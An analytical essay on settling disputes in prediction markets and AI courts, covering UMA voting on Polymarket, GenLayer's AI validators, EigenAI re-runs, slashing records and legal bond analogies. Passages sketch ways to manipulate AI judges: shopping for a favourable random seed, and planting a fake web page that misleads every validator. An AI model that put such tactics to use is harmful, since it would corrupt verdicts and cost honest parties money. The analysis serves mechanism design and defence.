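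In the Strategy market, traders bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, disclosed the sale of 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The final answer was still No, which had 98.6% of the voting power in the last vote, which ended on 3 June, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

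William Wood and Thomas Bush, who held Yes shares, sued Polymarket, its holding entities and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in a New York state court on 3 July. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports that, according to the complaint, the market's rules named the company's filing as the source that would settle the question. This is one side's account, and the verdict could still be defensible if the wording required more than a sale, for instance that the sale be public by the deadline.

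The 98.6% majority is weaker evidence for No than it looks, because the payoffs would produce much the same vote if nearly everyone merely expected No to win. Under the rules described above, a voter with $10,000 staked lost $10 by dissenting, while one who joined the majority gained about 14 cents from the dissenters' penalties. The market had also resolved to No twice before the final review, so No was the obvious answer for voters to coordinate on.

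The suit also shows that victims may sue the platform when penalties don't compensate them. Most UMA voters are anonymous, so the two traders sued Polymarket, the party they could find. They did so even though Polymarket's terms of use, as Osipovich and Kessler note, disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. A court that relied on anonymous AI operators would probably attract the same kind of claim.

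### Voters who bet

Osipovich and Kessler's article was part of a Wall Street Journal investigation into who votes on disputes. According to Chepkova's summary of the findings, at least 60% of active UMA voters were directly linked to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. *Strange Judges*, a newsletter by readon, puts the number of disputes with a financially interested voter at more than 300.

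The 60% figure is less damaging than it sounds, because a person can have a Polymarket account without betting on the disputed question. The concentration of votes is more serious. Ten wallets with just over half the stake can block any answer, since that takes only a little more than 35%, though they need other voters to reach the 65% required to approve one.

Devor found conflicts of interest much more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 markets that went to a UMA vote over four months, 36 (72%) included voters with live bets on the result, and those voters always voted the way they had bet. The gap between 72% and the Journal's one in five is far too large to be sampling error. The two analyses presumably differ in how they linked wallets to accounts or in what they counted as a stake. Both could miss voters who bet through a second, unconnected wallet.

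Every interested voter sided with their own bet, but this does not prove that the bet decided the vote. A trader who has studied the rules and concluded that the answer is No will buy No shares and then vote No. To separate belief from interest, researchers would need to compare bettors with other voters in the same disputes, especially where the bettor had bought before the ambiguity arose. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation if an interested voter regularly switched sides when their bet did.

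One such voter, a committee member known as Scout, has defended the practice. He worked for UMA.rocks, a startup that pools holders' tokens and has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. UMA.rocks removed him after allegations of market manipulation. He denied the allegations but admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he had bets. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". According to readon, he also said that voters with no money on a question spend "five minutes max" on research.

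UMA's penalties support his point. For a voter with $10,000 staked, the difference between voting with and against the majority is only about $10. If five minutes' work costs $1, as in Liu and colleagues' middle estimate, it pays only if it raises the chance of matching the majority by at least ten percentage points. Twenty minutes' work, at $4, would have to raise it by at least forty points. A trader with $5,000 on the outcome has a strong reason to read the rules closely, but also a reason to vote for the answer that pays. Cheap AI research could help voters who have only their stake at risk by lowering the cost of reading, but it wouldn't remove the trader's conflict of interest, which would remain with whoever operated the model.

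Both companies deny that this corrupts the results. Polymarket told Devor that slashing creates "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome", whatever bets a voter holds. That is hard to reconcile with a penalty of 0.1%. A voter with $51,000 staked and $5,000 in shares who voted for the answer that made the shares pay out would lose $51 of the stake, and only if that answer lost the vote. Polymarket's claim is also limited to verifiable outcomes, which excludes the markets that are hardest to settle.

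UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, made a stronger reply when he said that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If the interested voters were few and held little stake, removing them would have left the result unchanged. Devor's sample does not refute Lambur's claim, because it counts markets with at least one interested voter and does not measure how many votes those voters controlled.

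But a voter can also influence a result by announcing how they will vote. One of the markets Devor examined asked whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. About $12 million depended on the answer. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On the evening of 29 March, the market's estimate of the chance of a Yes rose as high as 96.5%. There was no fresh news, but somebody with about 10% of the UMA vote had announced on Discord, where voters debate, that they would vote Yes.

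Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, the odds flipped, and the market resolved to No. Two of the people who voted No held bets that paid out on No.

Voters can still announce their votes when the votes are sealed, and an announcement can be worth more than the vote itself. Trading on Polymarket continues during the voting period, so somebody with 10% of the tokens could buy shares at 50 cents, announce how they intend to vote, and sell at 96 cents before the result. They would make money whether or not the announcement changed the verdict. Devor reports no evidence that the Yes voter did this, but none of the penalties in UMA's rules would apply to it. Estimates of the gain from corruption would also leave out this profit if they counted only the value of a wrong verdict.

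The episode also shows how strongly voters respond to signals about how others will vote. The crypto news outlet DL News has reported that some UMA voters side with the expected majority even when they disagree with it. In the Trump and Xi market, the signal came first from a large holder and then from Polymarket. If dozens of voters change their minds after Polymarket comments, the platform is close to deciding the market itself, but without the responsibility that a formal decision would bring.

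Clarifications are routine. Nechepurenko found 1,549 in blockchain records, all issued by the markets' creators. Of those that could be matched to a particular oracle request, 83% came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer. Traders may therefore have bought shares before they knew exactly what the question meant. A clarification can fix a badly worded market, but it also lets the creator adjust the rules after seeing who stands to win.

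### Changes to the system

UMA's main reform so far came in August 2025, when its token holders approved a version of the oracle that can restrict proposals to an allowlist of addresses. Premature proposals cause most challenges, so admitting only experienced proposers was a sensible way to reduce pointless disputes. The lower dispute rate in Jia and colleagues' later data is consistent with such a reduction, but growth in the number of markets could explain it just as well. Nechepurenko cautions that it is impossible to tell from the current allowlist which restrictions applied to each past request.

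The reform would have helped most in a case like Ukraine's minerals deal, where a careful proposer would not have submitted Yes. It would not have helped once the question reached the token holders, because the list places no limit on who votes or what they have bet. Approved proposers can't settle what counts as a suit either. The reform also gives up some of the openness that Polymarket offers as a reason for using UMA, because whoever controls the list now decides who may give the first answer.

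Banning people with bets from voting would address the conflict more directly, but anonymous voters could evade the ban by betting from another wallet. Identity checks would make the ban easier to enforce, and UMA would then resemble an ordinary arbitration panel more closely.

Kalshi, whose own staff settle its markets, told Devor that it words its contracts carefully to prevent disputes. Polymarket's separate American platform also doesn't use UMA. Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither company had got the process right. In-house staff don't have to guess how a majority will vote, and traders know whom to hold responsible. But the traders then depend on a company with its own interests to act with integrity, and there is no operator's bond to compensate them if the company fails to do so.

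Coplan has called the present process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. By October 2026 Polymarket was testing a rebuilt system with what Smith (2026), in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*, calls modular oracles. Modular oracles should make it easier to settle different kinds of question in different ways, such as using a data feed for prices and a panel for disputed news. They could also let Polymarket try an AI judge on a narrow class of markets before using it for harder questions, such as those about a war or what someone wore.

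The old procedure was still in use in early December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that a market on bitcoin wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unknown inventor, had gone to final review after traders challenged two successive proposals to resolve it as Yes.

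## The record of AI courts, inference networks and proof-of-stake chains

GenLayer uses language models to settle disputes, a job done mostly by human voters on Polymarket. In July 2026 the foundation behind GenLayer and 26 other organisations launched Internet Court, which The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes as an open standard for disputes between AI agents that trade for people or businesses. It links existing systems for identity, contracts, escrow and payment, and uses GenLayer, Kleros and UMA for disputes, so AI models, human jurors or token holders might decide a case. The article reports plans and partners but no decided cases, and discloses that it features a client of a company with ties to an investor.

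### A case before GenLayer

Suppose the dispute over the $10,000 online shop goes to GenLayer. The network picks five validators, its name for operators, and makes one the leader. As GenLayer describes the process, the leader runs the contract with its own language model and proposes a result, such as paying the freelancer. The other four run the contract themselves and submit encrypted votes. The leader then reveals its data and the others their votes. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result, and anyone may appeal until the finality window closes, after which nobody can change it.

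The developer who writes the contract decides what counts as agreement, and can either require identical answers or have a language model compare the answers against set criteria. Requiring identical answers works well when the only question is who gets the money. If the judges had to set a partial refund, one might say $3,000 and another $3,500, and the developer would have to decide in advance whether those amounts agree.

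The client appeals and posts a bond. Seven new validators review the decision, and if they reject it, a panel of 11 drawn from both earlier groups decides the case again under a new leader. GenLayer Labs' *GenLayer Fee Distribution Simulator*, a program for testing the payment rules, sets the later panels at 23, 47, 95 and so on up to 1,000, the most validators the network allows at one time. The last appeal therefore goes to the entire network, and no higher body can correct its decision.

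Few cases would get that far, because each appeal roughly doubles the work. If every appeal reopened the case, the validators would run their models 4,060 times by the time the panel of 1,000 had finished. Liu and colleagues used a figure of 20 cents for a quick check with an AI agent. At that price per run, the total would be $812, or about 8% of the escrow.

An appellant who wins gets back one and a half times the bond, and one who loses forfeits all of it. Somebody with no interest in the case should appeal only if the chance of winning is above two thirds, the same threshold as for a disputer on UMA. But if the bond were $200, the client would gain $10,100 by winning, so an appeal would be worthwhile with a 2% chance of success. Unless the bond is much larger, losing parties will appeal most verdicts, including correct ones.

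GenLayer justifies its panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result under which larger panels are more accurate if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and the judges' errors are independent. Independence is the weak point, as it was in Kota's test. If a thousand validators run the same dozen models, they provide closer to a dozen independent judgments than a thousand.

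GenLayer asks validators to run different models, but its own research may lead them to choose the same ones. In a roadmap from around the start of 2026, GenLayer planned a test network, Bradbury, partly to find out which language model was best for each contract. Once validators know which model is best, they have good reason to run it. The average validator would then be more accurate, but the panel would lose much of the variety that makes an appeal useful.

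### What a validator can lose

A GenLayer validator must stake at least 42,000 GEN, the network's token. GenLayer's published rules mostly put this stake at risk for conduct other than wrong verdicts. The two examples on GenLayer's list of slashable conduct both involve missing a time limit, either for running a transaction or for an appeal. GenLayer's notes for the fee simulator add a third ground for slashing and distinguish losing stake from losing fees.

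| What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|
| A validator does not respond in time | A percentage of its stake |
| A validator commits a fault that software can prove, such as a cryptographic failure | A larger percentage of its stake |
| A validator votes against a clear majority | A penalty based on its fee for the round |
| An appellant fails to overturn a result | The whole appeal bond |
| A majority gives a wrong verdict and nobody overturns it | Nothing |

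If an appeal succeeds, the validators who formed the first majority also pay a penalty, but the notes do not specify the amount. The fee simulator models the rules before they go live, so the final rules may differ.

Charging dissenters only a fee limits the harm from penalising disagreement, because a validator that reads the agreement correctly but is outvoted loses a small sum and keeps its deposit. But the deposit of 42,000 GEN then does little to deter bribery. A validator that sells its vote has still responded on time and broken no rule that software can check, so it keeps its deposit too.

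GenLayer's *Economic Model* also extends slashing to validators "acting maliciously or incompetently", and the network's staking rules, updated in June 2026, extend it to those who support fraudulent transactions. Neither phrase comes with a test for distinguishing an incompetent verdict from a correct but unpopular one. If the network slashed stakes for incompetence, the evidence would have to come from an appeal, which would show only the verdict of a larger group of models.

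The main protection against bribery is that a briber cannot know who will judge the case. If colluders make up 10% of the draw, they will hold at least three of the five seats in about one case in 117, and a majority of the seven appeal seats in about one appeal in 370. A client who appeals will usually get an honest hearing, as long as the colluders remain a small minority and the honest judges' models can get the case right.

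Whether they remain a small minority depends on how the network draws its panels. A validator's weight in the draw is the square root of the sum of 60% of its own stake and 40% of the stake others have delegated to it. Doubling the stake adds only about 41% to the weight, which GenLayer presents as a way to stop large holders from dominating. But as with the square-root voting described earlier, holders can gain weight by splitting their stake. Someone with 4.2 million GEN gets ten times as much weight from running 100 validators with the minimum stake each as from running one. The minimum stake and the limit of 1,000 places restrict this tactic but don't remove the incentive.

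A validator that leaves must wait seven days for its money, so it can't give a bad verdict and withdraw at once. Every slash is delayed by 24 hours, which leaves time to stop a mistaken one. People who delegate tokens to a validator share its losses, so they have a reason to care how it behaves, though they may find that hard to judge.

The penalty systems, like the AI judges, have needed debugging. GenLayer's *Changelog* for its validator software includes one fix to stop the network banning validators over temporary errors and another for bans that occurred when a validator ran several transactions in parallel. A ban is different from slashing, which takes some or all of a validator's deposit, and test networks exist to find such bugs. Still, the same faults on a network with real deposits could have cost honest operators money.

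GenLayer reported about 12,000 decisions a day in November 2026, when its network was still in beta. That figure measures use and does not show how many decisions were wrong. The roadmap from the start of the year described staking as just launched and the system of fees and penalties as unfinished, with final security audits to follow before the main network opened. GenLayer's published rules on staking, slashing and appeals include no error rate and no count of reversals or slashed validators. A record of appeals would be the easiest to publish, and it would at least show how often a second set of models disagreed with the first.

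### Re-running the model

EigenAI requires every checker to run the same model on the same type of processor, so that any difference in the output is evidence against the operator. GenLayer's judges, by contrast, are meant to differ so that they don't make the same mistakes.

In the escrow case, the process would start with a signed request that fixes the model, the software version, the processor type and the seed (a number that determines the model's random choices). The request can also include a digital fingerprint of the documents the model will read. The operator runs the model, which rules in favor of the freelancer, and then publishes the encrypted record described earlier.

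If the client files a formal challenge, each member of the verifying committee sets up a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the owner is not supposed to be able to read. Several parties hold pieces of the decryption key and release them only to enclaves that prove they are running the approved code. Inside the enclave, the member decrypts the case and repeats the run. If the operator fails the two-thirds test, it loses its bond and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.

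This works well against an operator that took a bribe and edited the answer. The committee's runs would produce a verdict for the client, and the $10,000 would also go to the right person. But the challenge wouldn't correct a misreading by the model itself. Alves and colleagues accordingly define integrity as the output that the declared model gives to the declared request. Stone (2026) points out in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between AI agents, that a valid cryptographic proof of what an agent did doesn't establish that the agent met the contract.

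Exact repeatability also makes it easier to shop for a verdict. Suppose the model rules for the freelancer on 20% of seeds. A freelancer who can choose the seed and run the same model privately has an 89% chance of finding a favourable seed within ten attempts. The freelancer then submits the request with that seed, the operator runs it honestly, and every re-run gives the same verdict. This would probably work with some models, since GPT-4o often contradicted itself in Wen and colleagues' repeated tests. An AI court could prevent it by drawing the seed at random after both sides have submitted their evidence.

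Under the two-thirds rule, a little over a third of the committee can have an honest operator slashed by falsely reporting a mismatch, and the verifiers receive part of the money. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake, but a small committee may not reflect the whole pool. If a quarter of the stake is dishonest and the committee has nine members, there is a 17% chance that four or more are dishonest, which is enough to have the operator slashed. Enclaves should make false reports difficult, provided that the vote comes from inside the enclave and the owner can't alter it afterwards. A larger committee would also help.

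How often somebody has to challenge depends on what happens to the bribe. In the paper's formula, an operator that cheats gains G if nobody challenges and loses its stake S if somebody does. Cheating then loses money when the chance of a challenge is above

G / (G + S)

For a $2,000 bribe and a $5,000 stake, that threshold is about 29%. The paper's diagram uses G/S instead, which gives 40%. The 40% figure is correct if the operator keeps the bribe even when caught, as the earlier sections assumed. A freelancer who pays the bribe in advance is unlikely to recover it, so a platform should plan for the higher rate.

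The evidence for EigenAI comes from tests of the computation. Making outputs repeatable adds only about 1.8% to a model's response time, and outputs still matched when other programs competed for the same processor. Alves and colleagues say they set out to measure the cost of a full challenge, but they report no result for it and describe no live dispute or slash.

EigenAI also cannot yet exactly repeat the work of an agent that uses outside tools. If the model searches the web for evidence, a page it read may have changed by the time a verifier checks it. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of tool calls to the receipt. Until then, EigenAI suits cases in which both sides submit a fixed file. GenLayer's validators can read live web pages, but they can't prove afterwards that they reasoned as they claimed.

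### What slashing has caught

The longest records of slashing come from blockchains, where validators check signatures and keep the ledger but do not decide contested questions. These records are therefore of little use for predicting how accurate an AI judge would be, though they do indicate which kinds of operators automatic penalties tend to affect.

Ethereum's validators have faced slashing since December 2020. By September 2025, when more than a million validators were active, the network had slashed fewer than 500. The best-known cases were accidents. In February 2021 Ethereum slashed 75 validators belonging to the company Staked after a fault in the company's own setup made them sign conflicting blocks. In September 2025 it slashed 39 in a single episode, apparently because operators ran the same validators on two systems during maintenance.

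The usual mistake, and an easy one to make, is letting a backup machine start while the main one is still running, so that both sign with the same key. Keeping a backup is normally a sensible way to avoid losing income if the main machine fails, but here it leads to slashing instead of the mild penalty for going offline. According to eth2book, simple precautions are enough to protect a validator from ever being slashed.

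Aztec, a newer network built on Ethereum, reports a similar pattern. Almost all its slashes are for inactivity, and duplicate signatures nearly always come from an operator running two machines with the same keys, "not malice". A validator commits the inactivity offence if it misses at least 90% of its duties in a period. Only duties for which there was something to sign are counted, so that a validator is not penalised for someone else's failure. Of the offences Aztec has defined, endorsing an invalid proposal is the closest to a wrong verdict, but Aztec does not yet penalise it.

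These cases show that slashing penalizes mostly honest people even when it requires hard proof. An AI court has to rely on much weaker proof, so an even larger share of its penalties would probably fall on honest operators. The records do not prove that slashing fails to deter attacks, since a successful deterrent leaves few attackers to catch. On Ethereum, almost no attacks on the ledger would be expected whatever the penalty, because an attack would need an enormous amount of stake.

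Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* explains that Solana's slashing program only records faults for now. The blockchain started without penalties because of the risk of accidents, after an error by one validator had stopped the network in 2022. It would be sensible for an AI court to record faults before penalising them too. A few months of records would show how often the rules would have penalised a correct verdict.

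Ethereum keeps penalties small for accidents, such as one company's faulty backup, by making the penalty depend on how many validators offend together. An upgrade in May 2025 cut the immediate penalty for a slashed validator from 1 ether to less than 0.01 ether, on a standard deposit of 32. A second penalty takes a fraction of the validator's deposit equal to roughly three times the share of all stake slashed within about five weeks. If validators with 1% of the stake offend in that period, each loses about 3% of its deposit. If validators with a third of the stake offend, as in an attack large enough to threaten the network, they lose their entire deposits.

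An AI court with a reliable reviewer could borrow this rule to give operators a reason to avoid the popular model. Suppose 60% of judges run the same model and all err together on 15% of verdicts. They lose their whole bonds each time, so each loses an average of 15% of its bond per verdict. Another 10% run a different model with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes. They lose 30% of their bonds when only they are wrong and everything when both models are, which averages about 6% per verdict. Penalising the minority creates the opposite incentive, because it makes the popular model the safe choice.

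The rule would also lead some operators to choose a much less accurate model because few others use it. On those numbers, the rare model would remain the cheaper choice until its error rate reached about 37%. Ethereum can treat simultaneous offences as a sign of attack because separate validators rarely double-sign in the same month by chance, but AI judges that share a model are often wrong together without colluding.

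The record of restaking is too short to add much. EigenLayer opened to services in April 2024 but did not switch on slashing until April 2025, so no operator could lose its deposit during the first year, and the absence of slashes in that period is not evidence of honest work. Each service on EigenLayer still has to write its own rules for when it can take a deposit, and the amount of stake it advertises means little without them.

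### Bonds that nobody can take

An operator can also escape a penalty through a gap in the contract. Dria, a company that builds networks of AI models, held a public contest, with $21,000 in prizes, for outside reviewers to examine the code of its Swan project. Operators had to register and stake tokens to answer questions with a language model or check other operators' answers. CodeHawks' *No Slashing Mechanism Allows Malicious Oracles to Exit Without Consequences*, a finding from that contest, reported that the registry had no way to take the stake. An operator could also unregister at any time and withdraw the whole stake immediately.

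S was zero in the earlier formula, so a larger stake would not have strengthened the deterrent. The registry made operators solve a small computing puzzle for each answer, but that only limits spam, since a false answer takes no more computing than a true one. The reviewer described how one person could register two addresses, submit a wrong answer from the first, approve it from the second, and leave with both stakes and the fees.

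The contest's judge accepted the finding as valid, rated it medium severity, and filed it under the registry's lack of a whitelist, a list of approved operators. A whitelist might stop someone from checking their own work under another name, which a penalty alone would not do.

The reviewer recommended a withdrawal delay of, for example, seven days, a dispute period within that delay, and slashing for provably malicious behaviour. The delay has to outlast the dispute. If a client takes five days to object and the appeal takes another four, an operator that requests its deposit on the first day can withdraw it two days before the result. To prevent this, the contract would have to freeze the deposit as soon as someone objects. It would also need a way to prove that a language model's answer was malicious, which a slashing function does not provide.

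The *Security Overview* of Inference.net, a network for running AI models, describes a system on trial with tokens that have no value. One group of officials can freeze an operator's account so that it can't withdraw its stake before being penalized. After at least a day, a second group can slash the stake and choose the amount. Possible reasons include processing jobs maliciously and lying about hardware. The operator can submit evidence in the meantime, but the officials cannot reverse a slash.

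Human officials, unlike automatic slashing, can treat carelessness more leniently than corruption, but the operator then depends on their honesty. A dishonest official could take a good operator's deposit. Confiscated tokens go to accounts that the protocol controls.

Inference.net also exempts delegated tokens from slashing. Only the operator's own stake and its uncollected commissions and earnings are at risk. Delegators can withdraw even while the operator is frozen. This is fair to small investors, who have no practical way to check what a model is doing on someone else's server.

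The exemption becomes dangerous if delegated tokens also count towards a vote. Imagine an AI judge with $5,000 of its own money and $95,000 from delegators. It votes with the weight of $100,000 and can lose only $5,000. If only a share s of the stake can be slashed, the condition for a panel becomes

W ≥ π / (αs)

To secure the $10,000 escrow by simple majority, the panel needs $20,000 in stake if all of it is at risk, but $400,000 if only 5% is. Chainlink has the same gap between total stake and stake at risk, on a larger scale, because it exempts ordinary token holders from penalties. GenLayer avoids the gap by making delegators share the losses, but this also penalises people who had no part in the verdict.

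Some bonded networks currently have no slashing. Safe Foundation's *Validator staking* sets out the rules for the beta version of Safenet, whose validators must keep an average of 3.5 million SAFE tokens staked to be fully eligible for rewards. Nobody can confiscate those tokens, so the worst penalty is a loss of rewards. A bribe therefore only has to exceed the income a validator puts at risk, rather than its deposit. This is a reasonable way to start while the software is new, as long as users don't count the deposits as protection.

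### A verifier with false information

All these penalties assume that the operator could have done better, or at least that it chose to do wrong. In April 2026 attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by restaked ether. They corrupted the data sources of an automated verifier that had to confirm an event before money could move, and it approved a transfer that it should have refused. The verifier checked blockchain records and used no language model, but an AI judge that reads web pages is open to the same kind of attack.

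Re-running the verifier on the same data would have produced the same approval, so EigenAI's trigger would not have gone off. A second verifier would have helped only if it had used different sources.

It is unclear whether the verifier had any bond at risk. Even a very large bond could not have deterred the thieves, because any money lost would have belonged to the verifier's operator. The condition for resisting a bribe compares the bond with what the operator is paid to cheat, but the thieves did not have to pay this operator anything.

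A bond could still have given the operator a reason to protect its sources. Suppose that adding an independent source costs $100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of such a deception from 1% to 0.2%. If the operator is sure to lose its bond after a false approval, paying for the source is worthwhile once the bond exceeds

$100,000 / 0.008 = $12.5 million

That is about 4% of what the attackers took. A bond can help only if the operator can foresee the attack. If the weakness is known, KelpDAO or any other customer could also insist on a second source in the contract, without a bond.

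A bond as large as the loss could have repaid the victims if the rules sent the money to them. But at the returns on staked ether cited earlier, locking up $292 million would cost between $13.7 million and $21.6 million a year, well over a hundred times the assumed price of the extra source. Insurance would probably be a cheaper way to compensate people for an event this rare.

The same danger is harder to detect with AI judges. A web page with fake test results for the checkout could mislead all five of GenLayer's validators, even if each ran a different model, and an appeal would add seven more validators reading the same page.

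## Bonds outside software, and legal proposals for AI agents

### Why collect the money in advance

A client who loses $10,000 to a wrong verdict could sue the operator. Relying on lawsuits would spare honest operators the cost of a locked deposit, but a lawsuit works only if the operator has the money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who may cause an accident. Liability of $100,000 deters this person no more than liability of $30,000, because either one takes everything they own. People who cannot pay in full, whom lawyers call judgment-proof, take too little care and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

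The main legal argument for bonds is that without a bond, an operator could set up a company with $500 in the bank, judge escrows worth millions, and let the company go bankrupt after the first lawsuit.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when people are liable only for negligence, because anyone who takes proper care pays nothing. Slashing after a reversal is closer to strict liability, since the operator loses the bond however careful it was. In the earlier example, an operator needed a bond of $4,221 and a fee of $118 to $123 to make refusing a $2,000 bribe worthwhile. If an investigation could always tell whether an overturned operator had worked honestly and carefully, the bond would fall only slightly, to $4,010, but the fee would fall to between $12 and $16, because honest mistakes would no longer cost the operator anything.

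EigenAI's re-run is a partial version of such an investigation, since it can prove that the operator ran the promised model and reported its answer. But if the platform slashed only operators that failed this test, a client who lost money to an honest mistake would get nothing from the bond.

Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with people who can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay only $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, a fair premium would be $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. An insurer that can observe how careful the person is can lower the premium for good precautions. Otherwise, insurance makes people less careful, and requiring minimum assets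 may work better.

An asset requirement shuts out people who would do more good than harm but don't have the money. In Shavell's model, the best requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm. An AI court might use both an asset requirement and insurance. Insurance could encourage accuracy because an insurer can test an operator's model on cases with known answers. But an insurer can't easily detect a bribe, so the operator should still have its own money at risk.

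### Texas oil producers

Texas provides a real-world test of requiring judgment-proof firms to post bonds. An oil well has to be plugged at the end of its life to stop it from leaking. If the producer goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to pay to plug it. A law passed in June 2001 required all producers to obtain financial cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), premiums depended on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

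Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by comparing producers that were already bonded with those not yet bonded. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose their dates.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. Small firms accounted for nearly all of the increase. Among the smallest fifth of firms, with annual revenue below about $27,000, the share leaving rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002. Among the largest fifth, it stayed at about 7%.

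| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease among departing firms | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | −22% to −24% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69%, or −51% when compared with Louisiana |
| Oil and gas output of the smaller 80% of firms | −5% |

Part of the improvement came from a change in who operated the wells. The firms with the worst environmental records left, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better records. The smallest 60% of firms gave up 12.8% of their high-quality leases in the year the law took effect, compared with 3.9% in the years around it.

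The evidence on departures is the strongest because the state set the dates. The environmental results rely more on comparing Texas before and after the law, and the fall in violations is only borderline statistically significant. The comparison with Louisiana supports the results for orphan wells and blowouts, since neighbouring producers did not show the same change.

Some of the firms that left may have been safe but poor. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to revise the law argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price.

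A bond requirement could similarly push operators with inaccurate models out of an AI court, especially if an outside guarantor priced the bonds by accuracy. But a wrong verdict may look the same as a right one, which would make it harder to detect than an unplugged well. A shift to a few large operators could also leave a panel with fewer independent models. The oil industry doesn't have this problem, because oil from one large producer is as good as oil from ten small ones.

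The Texas bonds were also far smaller than the possible harm. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 or more wells posts a $250,000 bond, and that plugging a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. If a company abandoned 100 wells, the bond would cover 6% to 13% of the cost of plugging them. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average plugging cost in 11 of 13 states.

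One deposit covering 100 wells has the same weakness as one deposit covering forty escrows. To correct this, Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more at-risk wells and limits the use of a single bond for many wells when the risk of abandonment is high, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

Firms can also move the liability to somebody who can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue. Transferred wells keep producing about as much as others, but a smaller share of them get plugged. A large AI company could likewise send its riskiest disputes to a poorly funded affiliate. Requiring a separate bond for each verdict, in proportion to the money in dispute, would make this pointless.

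### Guarantors who go looking

Criminal defendants are often judgment-proof too. In American commercial bail, a bond dealer guarantees that a defendant will appear in court, in return for a nonrefundable fee. If the defendant misses the trial, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to find them before losing the bond.

In *The Fugitive*, Helland and Tabarrok (2004) studied about 36,000 felony defendants whom courts in large American counties released between 1988 and 1996. They matched defendants who had similar charges, criminal records and personal characteristics but different release terms, because judges don't choose those terms at random.

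Defendants with a dealer's bond were 28% less likely to miss court than similar defendants who had only promised to return. Defendants who had paid the full bail in cash appeared about as reliably as those with a dealer's bond. Among defendants who missed court, those with a dealer's bond were 53% less likely to remain at large for more than a year than those who had only promised to return, and 64% less likely to remain at large than those who had paid cash.

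The likely reason is that forfeited cash gives nobody a financial reason to look for the defendant, while a dealer stands to lose money until the defendant is back in custody. Dealers also try to prevent flight by reminding clients of court dates, making some of them check in, and asking relatives to co-sign or pledge property. Defendants with nothing of their own to lose may still not want a relative to lose a house.

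A company that guaranteed an operator's bond would have similar reasons to test the operator's model, inspect its security and demand a guarantee from its parent firm. The guarantor could not pursue an operator it couldn't identify, so this arrangement suits a court with registered operators better than an anonymous network.

Matching can't rule out differences that the records don't show. Helland and Tabarrok tested for such differences by comparing how often defendants were rearrested for new crimes. The rates for bail bond dealers' clients and defendants released on a promise to appear differed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the groups were similar. A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI operators is that defendants know exactly how to avoid the penalty, and the court can easily see whether they appeared. An AI operator can do everything right and still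 lose its bond over a difficult case.

Private enforcement can also harm people. Hammill (2022) describes a 2017 case in Montana, which did not regulate bounty hunters. Five members of a paramilitary group kicked in a man's door at night and seized him at gunpoint while his wife and small daughter watched. Challengers of AI verdicts can't do that, but they too need rules against harassment if they earn money by getting operators' bonds slashed.

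### A fine that made parents later

Penalties can also backfire. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini ran a 20-week experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. They counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. After twelve weeks, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

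| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | With the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known how the centres would react to repeated lateness, or whether they might exclude the child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment, and they remembered this after the fine ended. The fine was also attractive compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centre's owner kept the money, and the teachers who had to stay late received nothing extra.

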